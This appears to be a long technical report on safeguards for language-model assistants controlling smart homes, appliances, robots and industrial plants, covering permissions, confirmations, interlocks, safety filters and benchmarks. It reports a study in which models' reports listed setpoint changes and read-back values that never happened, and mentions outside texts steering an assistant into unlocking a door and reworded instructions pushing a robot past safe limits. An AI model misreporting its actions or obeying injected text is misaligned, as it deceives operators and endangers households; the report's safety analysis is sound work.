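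Read-only access lets the model report on the home but not change anything, so it protects the devices more than it protects privacy. *I let Claude audit my messy Home Assistant setup* (Bhutani, 2026) describes connecting Anthropic's Claude to a real home. Claude described the main bedroom in detail, including ceiling lights at about 52% brightness and an air conditioner cooling to 24.2 °C. A few weeks of such readings would show when the house is usually empty. In the article's poll of 396 voters, 35% preferred read-only access with guardrails, 30% would give full access, 19% would allow troubleshooting only, and 16% would allow nothing. The voters were readers of an Android website, so they are probably keener on such technology than most people.

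Most households will want the assistant to change some things and leave others alone. A designer can sort actions by the harm that a mistake would do:

| Class | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | room temperature, whether the door is locked | allow for members of the household |
| Easily undone | lamps, the bedroom air conditioner | allow and log |
| Could let in an intruder or injure someone | unlocking a door, starting an oven | ask a person first |
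| No reason for an assistant to do it | switching off a smoke alarm | provide no function |

A single device can have actions in several classes. Locking the front door at the wrong moment may shut someone out, but unlocking it can let in a burglar. In the earlier test by Masood and colleagues, one small model responded to "secure the front door" by unlocking the door and then locking it. With separate classes, the system would have asked for confirmation before unlocking the door. A smart plug should take the class of whatever is plugged into it, so a plug that powers an electric blanket belongs in the same class as the oven.

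The rules can also depend on the person, the time and the place. For a household of two adults, Ana and Ben, and their daughter Mia, the record for the front door might look like this:

```json
{
  "device": "front_door",
  "allow": {
    "read_state": {"who": ["ana", "ben", "mia"]},
    "lock": {"who": ["ana", "ben", "mia"]},
    "unlock": {
      "who": ["ana", "ben"],
      "from": ["ana_phone", "ben_phone"],
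      "hours": ["07:00", "22:00"],
      "confirm": "pin"
    }
  }
}
```

If Ana asks a bedroom speaker to unlock the door at 21:00, the software finds her name under `unlock` but refuses because the speaker is not an approved source. If she asks from her phone, both the source and the hour are allowed, so the software requests her PIN. If Mia asks, the software refuses because her name is not listed under `unlock`. It also refuses any action that is not in the record, so if an update to the lock adds a function for creating guest codes, the assistant cannot use it until somebody adds a rule.

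A log lets the owner check afterwards which commands these rules allowed. Each entry should contain the request, the person who made it, the command, the answer to any question the system asked, and the outcome. It should also list the e-mails or other outside texts the model had read. Without that list, the owner may never learn that one of them led the model to open the door while everyone was at work.

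### What current assistants allow

The main platforms treat the same command, unlocking a door, quite differently:

| Route to the home | Devices within reach | Unlocking a door |
|---|---|---|
| Home Assistant, device control | those the user exposes | possible if the lock is exposed |
| Home Assistant, administrator functions | all | possible |
| Google Home, outside agents | all | blocked |
| Amazon Alexa | those the user links | off until the user enables it, then needs a PIN |
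| Homey through Google Assistant | those the user links | needs a PIN for each lock the user selects |
| LG ThinQ through ChatGPT | at first, air conditioners and air purifiers | no locks among the first devices |

#### Home Assistant

Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* explains how an outside application such as Claude or ChatGPT connects to the platform, which has two built-in sets of functions. "Device control" covers only the devices on the exposure list. "Home Assistant" can read everything and perform any action, but it requires an administrator's account. The main connection address offers both sets by default, along with any that other software adds later. A user who accepts the defaults and logs in as an administrator therefore gives the application full access to the home, including devices that are not on the exposure list.

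A read-only setting exists, but it is off by default and applies only to the main address. Each set of functions also has its own address, which is never read-only. Home Assistant is stricter with its own voice assistant and does not let voice satellites, the small microphones and speakers around the house, use the administrator set.

According to Home Assistant's *Best practices with Assist*, no device or sensor is exposed to Assist until the user chooses it, but some users report otherwise. Linwood, in *YAML configuration for exposed entities to local voice assistant*, found that Assist had exposed one of two door locks by default, and the forum post *Programmatically manage exposed entities for Assist/Ollama (WebSocket API)* mentions more than 300 items exposed by default. These accounts may reflect older versions or particular set-ups, but they are a good reason to check the list of exposed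 devices and sensors after installation, starting with the locks.

The confirmation mentioned in Home Assistant's instructions for connecting Claude comes from Claude's application, which asks before it uses a function unless the user has chosen to always allow that function. Home Assistant labels each function as read-only or destructive, and treats any unlabelled function as destructive. The labels apply to functions rather than devices, and one function may switch on any exposed device. A user who selects "always allow" because they are tired of approving lamps may therefore also let the model switch on the oven without confirmation.

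#### Google

Google's limits have changed several times and depend on how the user makes the request. In *Control your smart home devices with the Gemini mobile app on Android*, Willison (2024) quotes the phone app's original terms, which described home controls as "for convenience only, not safety- or security-critical purposes". The app could not perform some actions on gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors, and provided a link to the Google Home app instead. An undated Google help page lists the same exclusions. In the 2025 forum thread *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, Google's support staff advised a user to switch a watch back to the older Google Assistant for security-related actions.

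In September 2026 Google opened its home platform to outside agents through the Model Context Protocol, in early access for United States subscribers to its most expensive plan. According to *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* (Constantin, 2026), a connected agent can reach every device and its event history, but Google still blocks it from unlocking doors. Google also warns that connecting an agent can lead to "unexpected or even undesired behaviour". The block on unlocking doors leaves a wide range of other actions open, and some of these can also do harm, such as controlling a thermostat or a plug with a heater attached.

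Gemini for Home, Google's assistant for its own speakers, becomes available to everyone in the home as soon as the household switches to it. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* describes parental controls, an activity log, and a setting that restricts searches of camera history to people whose voices the system recognises, but it does not mention locks. Google's *100 things to try with the new Gemini for Home voice assistant* suggests "lock all the doors" as an ordinary command. Tedee describes a PIN of four to ten digits for unlocking through the older Google Assistant.

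Permissions for people are separate from those for AI agents. CE Pro's *Google Adds Granular Home Access Controls in Latest Google Home App Update* reports that parents can add children under 13 as members of the home, who may then unlock the front door after school. A ten-year-old can therefore have a permission that Google denies to an adult's AI agent. This is reasonable because the child is at the door and decides for herself to unlock it, while the agent may be acting on text from a stranger.

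#### Alexa, SmartThings, ThinQ and Homey

Alexa has stricter controls for opening or unlocking something than for closing or locking it. In the forum thread *Alexa voice command to open garage not working GDO blaQ*, a user could check and close a garage door by voice but could not open it. According to the reply, opening requires a setting in the Alexa app and a four-digit code. *Alarm.com Skill Enable secure commands*, from the security company Alarm.com, requires a four-digit PIN to unlock a door, open a garage or disarm an alarm. Instructions from the lock maker Solity (2026) also require a PIN for unlocking by voice. When Alexa could first unlock doors, Consumer Reports described the feature as off by default and requiring a spoken PIN every time. These controls are settings for the device or its link to Alexa, so they probably also apply under Alexa+, Amazon's newer assistant built on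 language models.

Samsung and LG have both connected outside models to their platforms, according to *외부 AI에 문 여는 스마트홈…제미나이가 펫 돌보고, 챗GPT가 가전 제어* (류, 2026), an article in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times. LG linked its ThinQ platform to ChatGPT in August 2026. It limited the early risk by starting with air conditioners and air purifiers, and it plans to add other appliances gradually. Samsung's SmartThings uses Gemini to create routines and to run a pet-care assistant, which turns a goal the user types into a plan of action. It is unclear which SmartThings actions need a person's approval. This matters more when the user gives a goal instead of a single command, because someone who approves "keep the dog comfortable" has not necessarily agreed to open a window.

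*Enable PIN Protected Devices for Google Assistant* explains how users of the Homey platform can set a four-digit code and choose which locks, alarms and garage doors require it. Google Assistant then asks for the code before operating those devices. Homey also lets ChatGPT and Claude connect directly, bypassing Google Assistant. A user who has protected a lock in Google Assistant should test whether it is also protected when ChatGPT or Claude operates it.

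### When a question is worth asking

A confirmation question helps only if the person notices that something is wrong. Let *e* be the share of commands that are wrong, *k* the share of those that the person catches, *H* the harm from a wrong command, and *c* the cost of answering one question, measured in the same units as the harm. Asking is worthwhile when the harm it prevents on average exceeds its cost:

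*e* × *k* × *H* > *c*, or *H* / *c* > 1 / (*e* × *k*)

Suppose that 2% of commands are wrong and the person catches 90% of those when asked to confirm. The threshold is 1 / (0.02 × 0.9) ≈ 56, so asking is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong command is at least about 56 times as bad as the nuisance of being asked. Leaving a door unlocked overnight easily meets that threshold, but turning on a lamp by mistake falls far short of it. If the person has got used to tapping "yes" and catches only 25% of the mistakes, the threshold rises to 200.

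People read confirmation questions less carefully when there are more of them. If a household gives 40 commands a day and has to confirm each one, then at the same error rate, fewer than one question a day will concern a mistake. If only two of the 40 commands are risky and the system asks only about those, people are more likely to read the questions. This is the main reason to sort actions into classes before adding any confirmation.

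Habit also makes the record of past approvals hard to interpret. Approvals are evidence that the commands were correct only if the person read the questions, since someone who never reads them would also approve every command. Suppose someone has approved 300 commands for the bedroom air conditioner and refused none. With an error rate of *p*, the chance of no mistakes in *n* commands is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once *p* is greater than about 3/*n*. If the person read all 300 questions, the record is good evidence that the error rate is under 1%, and it may be safe to stop asking.

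A developer could let the model decide when to ask, but models sometimes ask when they don't need to and fail to ask when they should, as DS-IA's results on clear and ambiguous requests showed. Those requests tested unclear wording rather than permission, but if a model failed to ask as often about a front door, it would unlock the door without asking one time in four. A fixed rule can require confirmation for every unlocking, and the model's judgement is more useful for choosing between two lamps.

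#### What the question should contain

Ordinary code should write the confirmation question from the command. If the model writes it, the question may be about the hall light while the command unlocks the door. The approval should apply only to that device, action and set of values, and only for a short time, since approvals go out of date.

How a person confirms also matters. Tedee's caller on the answering machine could also say "yes", so a spoken yes shows only that somebody answered. A PIN is harder to get past, since a stranger with three attempts at a random four-digit code has a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing it. But guests can overhear a spoken PIN, and a code shared by the whole family does not show who used it. A tap on a particular person's unlocked phone avoids both problems, but only works if that person has the phone at hand.

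#### People who work around it or cannot answer

A strict confirmation step can push people towards a less strict route. In the forum thread *"Alexa, Open Overhead Garage Door" w/o PIN*, a user complains that giving Alexa the PIN is slow and asks how to avoid it. The user says Gemini opens the same door without a PIN, so they use Gemini in the car. The door is then only as secure as the Gemini route. Outright bans have a similar effect. One user in the 2025 thread returned to the older assistant on phone and watch after learning that Gemini could not operate PIN-protected devices. Another, who rides a motorcycle, wanted to give the PIN by voice.

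Some people cannot answer a confirmation request. A deaf person may miss a spoken question, and someone with a speech impairment may be unable to say a PIN that the recogniser accepts. The user may be asleep when a scheduled command runs, or may have fallen and be unable to reach a phone. A system should therefore offer more than one way to reply, such as speech and a wall button, and let the household name a second person to ask.

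The assistant also needs a rule for when nobody answers a confirmation request. If nobody confirms within a minute, the door should stay locked and the oven should stay off. The assistant should carry out stop commands, such as turning the oven off, without waiting for an answer, and it can tell the user afterwards. Heating is harder. If an elderly person's bedroom has dropped to 12 °C and nobody replies, leaving the heater off could be more dangerous than turning it on, and the household has to choose the rule beforehand.

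## Safety limits inside appliances, robots and industrial machines

If the household in the last example lets the heater come on without an answer, safety depends mainly on the heater itself. It must not overheat even if the assistant crashes or the network fails before the "off" command arrives.

The software layers can also share a mistake, such as a mistyped limit in the descriptor. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous, the validator misses one in ten of those, and the device's own protection fails one time in 1,000. If these failures are independent, one command in a million does harm (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.001). But if the device takes its limit from the same faulty descriptor as the validator, it fails whenever the validator does, and one command in 1,000 does harm.

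The last safety limit in a device needs its own sensor and a threshold that no command can change. It then also covers commands that bypass the assistant, such as those from the manufacturer's app or a knob on the front.

### Protection inside household appliances

A *thermal cut-out* is a switch that opens a heater's circuit when a part gets too hot. In a common type, a disc of two bonded metals bends as it warms because one metal expands more than the other. At a set temperature, the disc snaps into a new shape and separates the contacts. It has no software or network connection, so it works the same way whatever caused the overheating.

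Some cut-outs close again after cooling, so a heater with an unrepaired fault may switch on and off near its limit for hours. Other cut-outs stay open until somebody presses a reset button, which gives that person a chance to find the cause. A manufacturer should not offer this reset as a network command, because a model might use it repeatedly to clear what looks like an ordinary error.

An air conditioner's compressor must stay off for a time after each run because the refrigerant on one side is still at high pressure, and a motor that starts against this pressure can stall and overheat. The assistant's software can enforce this delay, but a timer in the unit's own controller also enforces it when someone uses the remote control. During the delay, the unit may report cooling mode while the compressor is off, which an assistant could mistake for a fault.

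A door switch in a microwave oven cuts the power when the door opens. Other appliances need a lock that holds the door shut while the inside is dangerous. An oven gets extremely hot during self-cleaning, so the door should stay locked until the oven's own sensor registers a safe temperature, even if an "unlock" command arrives earlier.

A manufacturer can also leave a function out of the network interface. If only a knob on the hob can turn on a burner, the person turning it on has to stand at the hob, where they can see anything left on it, such as a tea towel.

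### What the appliance standards require

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the main international standards for these protections. IEC 60335-1 covers household appliances in general, and further parts add rules for particular types. An amendment (IEC, 2006) defined "remote operation" as control by a command that someone can give out of sight of the appliance. Most commands from a language model fit that definition.

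If an appliance could become dangerous when operated remotely, the user must first switch it to remote mode on the appliance itself, and the appliance must show that it is in that mode. An oven may reject a valid start command because nobody has pressed its remote-start button. The appliance's own controls take priority over remote ones. A remote start also needs a set running time, unless the appliance stops by itself at the end of a cycle or can safely run continuously. The 2024 washing-machine part of IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* adds requirements for remote operation.

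The sixth edition of the general standard (IEC, 2020) extended the rules on communication software and added Annex U, which covers unauthorised access and transmission failures over public networks. According to UL, a testing and certification company, the new requirements include cryptography. Cryptography can show that a command came from an authorised account and arrived unaltered, but a harmful command from the owner's own assistant also meets both conditions. IEC specifies that the sixth edition applies only together with the product-specific parts of the standard that are based on it, so the new rules take effect at different times for different appliances.

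IEC 60730-1 covers the automatic controls inside appliances, such as thermostats and cut-outs. IEC's *Amendment 1* (2025) updates the appliance standard's reference to it. IEC 60730-1 sorts control functions into three classes:

| Class | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | ordinary operation, with no role in keeping the equipment safe | a room thermostat |
| B | preventing unsafe operation | a thermal cut-out |
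| C | preventing special hazards, such as an explosion | a gas burner control |

Software in classes B and C needs measures against its own faults, such as regular memory and processor tests. A home assistant's validator normally has no such measures, which is another reason not to count it as the appliance's protection.

### How EU law treats safety software in machinery

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It excludes most household appliances, which other EU laws cover, so it matters more for industrial robots than for home air conditioners.

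Under the regulation, software can be a safety component if a company sells it separately to perform a safety function and its failure would endanger people. A program that detects people in front of a forklift and applies the brakes could qualify, but one that only turns speech into transport requests normally would not, as long as something else prevents collisions.

Several requirements apply directly to machines that take commands over a network. Hazardous situations must not result from connecting another device, even a remote one, from errors in the control logic, or from a lost connection. The machine must not start unexpectedly, and nothing may prevent it from stopping after it receives a stop command. A manufacturer whose robot takes requests from a language model therefore has to plan for wrong requests and for requests that never arrive. The control system must also keep a record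 of safety-software versions for five years after each upload.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act so that its technical requirements for high-risk systems will no longer apply directly to machinery. The EU will instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation itself still applies from January 2027.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that the delay leaves AI-specific safeguards unsettled. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person, so the emergency brake never engages and there is no record of why. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the general health and safety requirements still apply in full during the transition. The forklift's manufacturer would therefore still have duties, but less detail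 on how they apply to a system that has learned to recognise people from examples.

### Interlocks in the controller's own cycle

Many industrial machines run under a programmable logic controller (PLC), a computer that reads sensors and operates motors, valves and grippers. A PLC repeats a short cycle, called a scan, in which it reads its inputs, evaluates its program and sends new commands to the equipment (*PLCBench*, 2026).

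An interlock is a rule in that program. *Spec2Control* (2025) gives the example of a high alarm that stops a pump. In *PLCWorld* (2026), a gripper must secure a part before lifting it. For a conveyor belt behind a safety gate, the program might contain these steps:

```text
1. read start_pulse, stop_pressed, gate_closed
2. running := (start_pulse OR running)
              AND gate_closed
              AND NOT stop_pressed
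3. motor := running
```

When a start command arrives, `start_pulse` is true for one scan. If the gate is open during that scan, `running` stays false and the command has no effect. If the gate is closed, the belt starts, and `running` keeps it going after the pulse ends.

Suppose somebody opens the gate an hour later. On the next scan, `gate_closed` is false, so `running` becomes false and the motor loses power. When the gate closes again, the belt stays stopped until it gets a new start command, because `start_pulse` and `running` are both false.

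A validator checks a command once, but this interlock checks the gate in every scan while the belt runs. It also reads the gate and acts on the reading within the same scan, which is why D'Agati and colleagues put their last check in the controller. With a 10-millisecond scan, the program responds to an open gate within about two scans. The belt may take half a second to stop, so the gate has to be far enough away that nobody can reach the belt before it stops.

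For the most serious hazards, plants use a separate safety controller with its own sensors, so an error in the ordinary program, which a language model may have written, does not disable the protection.

### Letting the model propose setpoints only

Several recent systems keep the language model one level above the PLC. For example, the model can request a reactor temperature of 118 °C instead of 120 °C, but ordinary control software decides how far to open the cooling valve. In *OperAItor* (2026), which uses a simulated chemical plant, the agent can request changes to permitted setpoints, production rates and auxiliary equipment. Any active interlock overrides the resulting command before it reaches the plant.

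Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, tested this approach on a real plant that supplies very dry air of the kind needed in some factories. Every command passed through the same fixed code, which checked these points in order:

1. The current run allows changes to this setpoint.
2. The value is within its permitted range.
3. No person has recently changed the plant's settings.
4. The change respects limits on step size, hourly change, total change and waiting time.

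The code then wrote the value, read it back and recorded the result. In 14 live runs, it received 61 commands and refused 25. Of those refused, 15 named a setpoint the run did not allow, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. The refusal rate is high partly because the models were given only the goal and had to discover the limits from refusals.

The models brought the humidity or temperature into its target range in 12 of the 14 runs. The other two runs started with an unusually warm chamber. In one, the model sent no command for three hours, and in the other, a safety rule ended the run after five refusals in a row. It is unclear whether either target could have been reached.

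The models' reports were less reliable than their commands. In at least four runs, the reports included setpoint changes that had not happened. One model sent no commands for more than three hours, but its reports listed five changes and gave values supposedly read back from the plant for four of them. Operators should therefore rely on the safety layer's record rather than the model's reports.

#### Safe steps that add up to a shutdown

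In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) gave models similar authority over a simulated chemical plant. The models could adjust nine setpoints, switch on ready-made control loops or run approved procedures, but they could not operate valves directly. A program simulated the next six hours with and without each proposed setpoint change, and rejected the change if it would cause or hasten a shutdown, or bring the pressure or temperature too close to its limit.

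Interlocks shut down the plant in only three of 156 runs, each time after a series of accepted changes. In one of them, the plant would have recovered without help, but GLM-5.2, an open model, made five changes in less than six hours that together set off slow swings in the flow between vessels. One vessel drained until its low-level interlock stopped the plant 16.5 hours into the run. The simulation had tested each change separately and covered only the next six hours. The interlock needed no prediction because it responded to the amount of liquid in the vessel.

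The benefit of the six-hour simulation is uncertain. Claude Sonnet-5 completed all 39 runs with or without it. Alhazmi also gave the simulator the plant's exact state and the coming disturbances, which a real plant would not have.

The models also ran the plant less well than its full conventional control system. The conventional system avoided every shutdown in the same scenarios and produced an average of 1,123 m³, compared with 987 to 1,058 m³ for the four model configurations. The models made a change in 40 of the 60 runs where the right response was to do nothing. They were better at diagnosis. Sonnet-5's final diagnosis was correct in 26 of 39 runs at its higher reasoning setting, compared with three for a simple table of alarm rules.

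### Robot skills with a motion check

A robot arm needs a geometric check as well. A command to pour water may name a real cup and a permitted angle, yet the arm may be unable to reach the cup without hitting a bottle. Hong, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs*, built a kitchen robot that handles the command in layers:

1. A camera system detects objects and places simple shapes for them in a three-dimensional model of the scene.
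2. The language model, Claude Sonnet 4, receives the list of objects and chooses a skill, such as picking up or pouring, with its parameters. It does not choose joint angles or paths.
3. Ordinary code checks the parameter types and ranges, and confirms that the named object is in the scene.
4. A motion planner turns the skill into stages. Picking up a cup, for example, consists of approaching, grasping, lifting and retreating. The planner looks for a path that the arm can follow without a collision.
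5. A program replays the whole motion in the scene model and sends it to the arm only if it passes.

If someone tells a robot to "pour the coffee into the cup" and there are two cups, a separate part of the system asks which one. This part can look up information but can't move the robot's arm. If the answer is still unclear, the robot stops.

Hong and colleagues compared the system with a hand-written script and with a version in which the language model chose the order of the actions. All three used the same robot and motion planner. These are the success rates on physical pouring tasks, with ten trials in each cell:

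| Task | Full system | Script | Model chooses the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source container | 80% | 90% | 60% |
| Several source containers | 70% | 40% | 30% |
| Different materials | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Cluttered scene | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Mean | 72.5% | 50.0% | 47.5% |

Each trial counts for ten percentage points, so small differences mean little. The version in the last column had the same format, reach and collision checks as the full system, so those checks alone do not make a robot good at its task. Without retries, the full system's mean fell to 25%, because many failures were temporary and another grasp or path would have worked.

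These figures measure completed tasks, so they don't show how many collisions the motion check prevented. A separate test of moving fruit into a bowl shows how the check can fail. The robot succeeded in nine of ten trials. In the tenth, the camera system estimated a position near the edge of its view incorrectly, and the arm hit something as it approached, even though the path was clear in the scene model of the kitchen.

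The system also gets no feedback while the arm is moving. If a person reaches for the cup after the check, the arm continues along its approved path. A contact or force limit in the arm's own controller can still stop it or soften the impact. The motion check does not model liquids either, so an approved pour may spill.

#### Similar designs with less evidence

*From World Action Models to Embodied Brains* (Liang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar division for robots in general. The model would request a capability or a change in the world, and separate software would choose the controller and verify the execution. The paper is a roadmap, so it has no results on how well the division works across different robots.

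In *A runtime that sits between an LLM and physical actuation*, a developer named Julio describes a working version of such a runtime for a mobile robot, a television and a robot vacuum. The runtime checks each proposed action against the device's declared limits. A second layer uses only live sensor readings, and neither the model nor the rest of the software can override it. Julio gives no test results.

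Another developer reported in a reply that rewording an instruction moved a robot's behaviour outside its safe limits in 44 of 50 paired trials, although the wording never looked unsafe. This is a reason to check the robot's action instead of the instruction's wording. The developer's safety check also fired in about 4% of harmless trials. At that rate, a robot with 50 harmless jobs a day would stop unnecessarily about twice a day, and its owner might be tempted to turn the check off.

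### A filter that changes the request

A *safety filter* replaces an unsafe request with the nearest safe one, whereas most of the checks above accept or reject a request. It works on quantities that change continuously, such as a robot's speed or a heater's power.

The designer first defines a function *h*(*x*) of the system's state *x*. The state is safe when *h*(*x*) is zero or positive, and all such states together form the *safe set*. For a water heater with a limit of 60 °C and a water temperature of *T*, a suitable function is

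*h* = 60 − *T*

The filter must keep *h* from falling below zero. One way is to limit how fast *h* may fall, with a stricter limit as it gets smaller. This is the control-barrier condition:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

The constant α is positive, and the designer chooses it. As long as the condition holds, *h* can't fall faster than exponential decay:

*h*(*t*) ≥ *h*(0) exp(−α*t*)

The right-hand side never reaches zero if *h* starts above zero, so the system stays inside the safe set. Among the inputs *u* that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the requested input, usually by minimizing the squared difference (*u* − *u*requested)².

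Suppose that the water is at 58 °C, α is 0.5 per minute, and *u* is the heating rate in °C per minute. Then *h* = 2. Heating reduces *h* at the rate *u*, so d*h*/d*t* = −*u*, and the condition becomes

−*u* ≥ −0.5 × 2, or *u* ≤ 1

The filter reduces a command of 3 °C per minute to 1 °C per minute, but would pass a command of 0.8 °C per minute unchanged. Without the filter, the water would reach 60 °C in 40 seconds and keep heating.

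The permitted rate depends on the current temperature:

| Water temperature | Highest permitted rate | Result of a request for 3 °C per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 50 °C | 5 | 3 |
| 54 °C | 3 | 3 |
| 58 °C | 1 | 1 |
| 59 °C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 60 °C | 0 | 0 |

If the heater starts at 58 °C and always uses the highest permitted rate, the temperature after *t* minutes is 60 − 2 exp(−0.5*t*) °C. It reaches about 59.3 °C after two minutes and 59.8 °C after five. A smaller α lowers the permitted heating rate. With α = 0.1 per minute, the heater could add only 0.2 °C per minute at 58 °C.

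Like clamping, the filter can't correct a misheard number, and the assistant should report the rate that the heater actually used.

#### What the filter needs to be right about

The guarantee assumes that the temperature reading is correct. If the sensor reads 2 °C too low, the filter treats water at 60 °C as 58 °C and still lets it heat by 1 °C per minute. The reading approaches 60 °C while the water approaches 62 °C. A designer who knows the sensor's largest error can lower the limit by that amount.

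The calculation also assumes that only the heater changes the temperature. Suppose a solar panel adds another 0.5 °C per minute to the tank. At 60 °C, the filter turns off the electric heater, but the water keeps warming because the filter does not control the solar circuit. A correct filter would include the solar heat in its equation and be able to stop the pump that delivers it.

The formula assumes continuous adjustment, but real software recalculates at intervals. If the program sets a rate of 1 °C per minute at 58 °C and then waits three minutes, the water reaches 61 °C. For this heater, with α at 0.5 per minute, any interval of up to two minutes avoids the overshoot if the model and sensor are exact. The heater still needs an independent thermal cut-out because the filter is software and may stop running while the heater is on.

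### Hazards outside the device's sensors

A portable heater that is working properly can still set fire to a curtain hanging against it. Its thermal cut-out measures the temperature inside the heater, and the fabric may catch fire before that temperature is high enough to open the switch. A tilt switch helps only if the heater falls over. The firmware treats the command to switch on the same way whether or not the curtain is there.

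Rules that involve more than one device, such as running the exhaust fan when the gas oven is on, also have to stay in the hub. Sensors can let a device respond to some outside hazards. For example, a carbon monoxide detector wired to a boiler can shut it off. But a manufacturer cannot fit a sensor for everything that people might leave near a heater.

For such products, a start button on the heater is a better safeguard than a more elaborate limit in its firmware, because the person who presses it is in the room and can first move a curtain away from the heater. A draught may still blow the curtain back after the person has left, so the heater should also switch itself off after a set time.

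## How the safeguards are tested

A manufacturer can test a heater's thermal cut-out by heating it until the switch opens. An assistant built on a language model needs more kinds of test, because the outcome also depends on how people word their requests, which devices the home has and how the software treats the model's output. A developer can start with quick tests of single parts and work up to real homes:

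| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests of the validator | whether the code accepts and rejects the right commands | which commands the model will write |
| Question sets with an answer key | how often the model's answer matches the key | what the commands do to the home |
| Simulators that execute commands | the effect of a series of commands, including on other devices | faults and physical effects that the programmers left out |
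| Real devices on a bench | real timing, firmware and network faults | what people say and what stands next to the device at home |
| Field use | failures with real people in real homes | mistakes that nobody notices, and rare harm unless many homes report it |

HomeBench and SmartIntent are question sets that can easily cover thousands of requests, but they do not test how a device, real or simulated, responds over time. A simulator carries out the commands, so a test can check the state of the home afterwards, whatever steps the model took. *HomeFlow* (2026), which trains and tests assistants in a simulated home, acknowledges that its simulator always responds to a command in the same way, whereas real homes have network delays and sensors that drift.

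*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a trial in a working installation, where the agent switched smart lights on and off and wrote automations that ran. The researchers also asked it for information from parts of the system that it had no permission to access. It tried the tools it had but could not get the information. A trial like this confirms that the parts work together and that a permission restriction is enforced, but measuring a failure rate requires hundreds of counted attempts.

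### What to count

Five measures cover most of what can go wrong with a command:

| Measure | What to count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Valid-output rate | replies in the right format whose commands the devices support | all replies |
| Rejection rate | impossible requests that the system refuses | all impossible requests |
| False-refusal rate | possible and harmless requests that the system refuses | all possible and harmless requests |
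| Unwanted-change rate | requests after which a device has changed that nobody asked to change | all requests |
| Hazardous-command rate | tests in which a harmful command reaches a device | all tests that offer a chance of harm |

Suppose that a test has 1,000 requests. The home can safely carry out 800 of them, 150 name a device that does not exist, and 50 are possible but dangerous, such as turning on a heater with a curtain against it. Three made-up assistants would score as follows:

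| Assistant | Valid output | Rejection | False refusals | Unwanted changes | Hazardous commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Does whatever the home can do, exactly as asked | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Does the same, but replaces a missing device with a similar one | 100% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 100% |

All three have the same valid-output rate. The obedient assistant in the middle row would get 95% of the requests right while carrying out every dangerous one.

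A test that only looks for the requested change can easily miss unwanted ones. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (2026) counts extra commands and missing commands separately, in a virtual home with 26 devices. Given the request "If there's no one at home, save energy", one version of its system, IoTGPT, correctly turned off the appliances but also sent a command to the door lock. Locking the door could shut out someone in the garden whom the presence sensor had missed.

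### A simulated home with 135 devices

*SMH-Bench*, from June 2026, has 1,100 tasks in 22 groups of 50. Of these, 550 are set in small flats averaging 5.5 devices and 330 in medium homes averaging 35. The other 220 are all set in one large home with 31 rooms and 135 devices, so any peculiarity of that home affects all 220 tasks.

GPT-5 wrote the requests based on the state of each home. The researchers then ran the reference answers in the simulator to confirm they worked, and human reviewers checked the wording. To score a model, the software compares the home's final state with the goal. All other devices must be unchanged, so a model fails if it dims the right lamp but also dims one in the hall. GPT-5 grades text replies, such as clarifying questions. Its grades matched those of human experts on 98% of 200 samples.

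The simulator rejects an invalid command only if it breaks one of the simulator's rules. In the published air conditioner example, the temperature function checks that the value is between 18 and 30 °C but does not check the mode, so it would accept a setpoint of 24 °C in fan-only mode. Several of the real device descriptions have the same gap.

Each of the 13 models took the test in two ways. In one-pass mode, it received the full state of the home and wrote a single answer. In interactive mode, it started with a list of rooms and devices and had to look up everything else through function calls. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average in both:

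| Type of task | Tasks | One pass | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple control | 150 | 95.3% | 94.0% |
| Several devices or conditions | 250 | 81.2% | 84.4% |
| Vague requests | 150 | 72.7% | 92.0% |
| Automations | 150 | 70.7% | 64.0% |
| Conversations over several turns | 200 | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| Remembered preferences | 100 | 88.0% | 86.0% |
| Questions about the home | 100 | 94.0% | 88.0% |
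| All tasks | 1,100 | 83.5% | 85.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was close behind in interactive mode, with 84.1%. With 1,100 tasks, chance can move a score by about two points either way, so this gap is too small to rank the two models.

Interaction helped most with vague requests, since the model could look at the home before deciding whether to act or ask. Automations were harder because the model had to write the trigger as well as the action. For a request such as turning off a light after fifteen minutes without movement in the kitchen, the trigger had to fire in exactly the same states as the reference trigger. A wrong trigger is also harder for a household to notice than a wrong command, because its effects come later.

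Models scored lower in larger homes. In one-pass mode, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 88.9% in the small homes to 76.8% in the large one. (The paper's text gives 95.3% and 83.8%, but only the lower figures, from its detailed results, fit the overall average of 83.5%.) On tasks with several devices or conditions, its score fell from 94.4% to 66.0%. On the same type of task in interactive mode, DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 80.8% to 14.0%. A developer who tests an assistant in a flat with six devices therefore learns little about how it will perform in a large house.

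#### Where the models went wrong

The researchers sorted the failures of four models by type. These are the main types in interactive mode, as shares of each model's errors:

| Error | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change to the home where the task needed one | 31.2% | 37.6% | 58.3% | 43.3% |
| Function call without a required value | 23.4% | 39.7% | 4.5% | 6.1% |
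| Function call with an empty value | 22.7% | 5.7% | none | 2.3% |
| Automation without a trigger | 9.2% | 4.3% | 22.1% | 6.5% |
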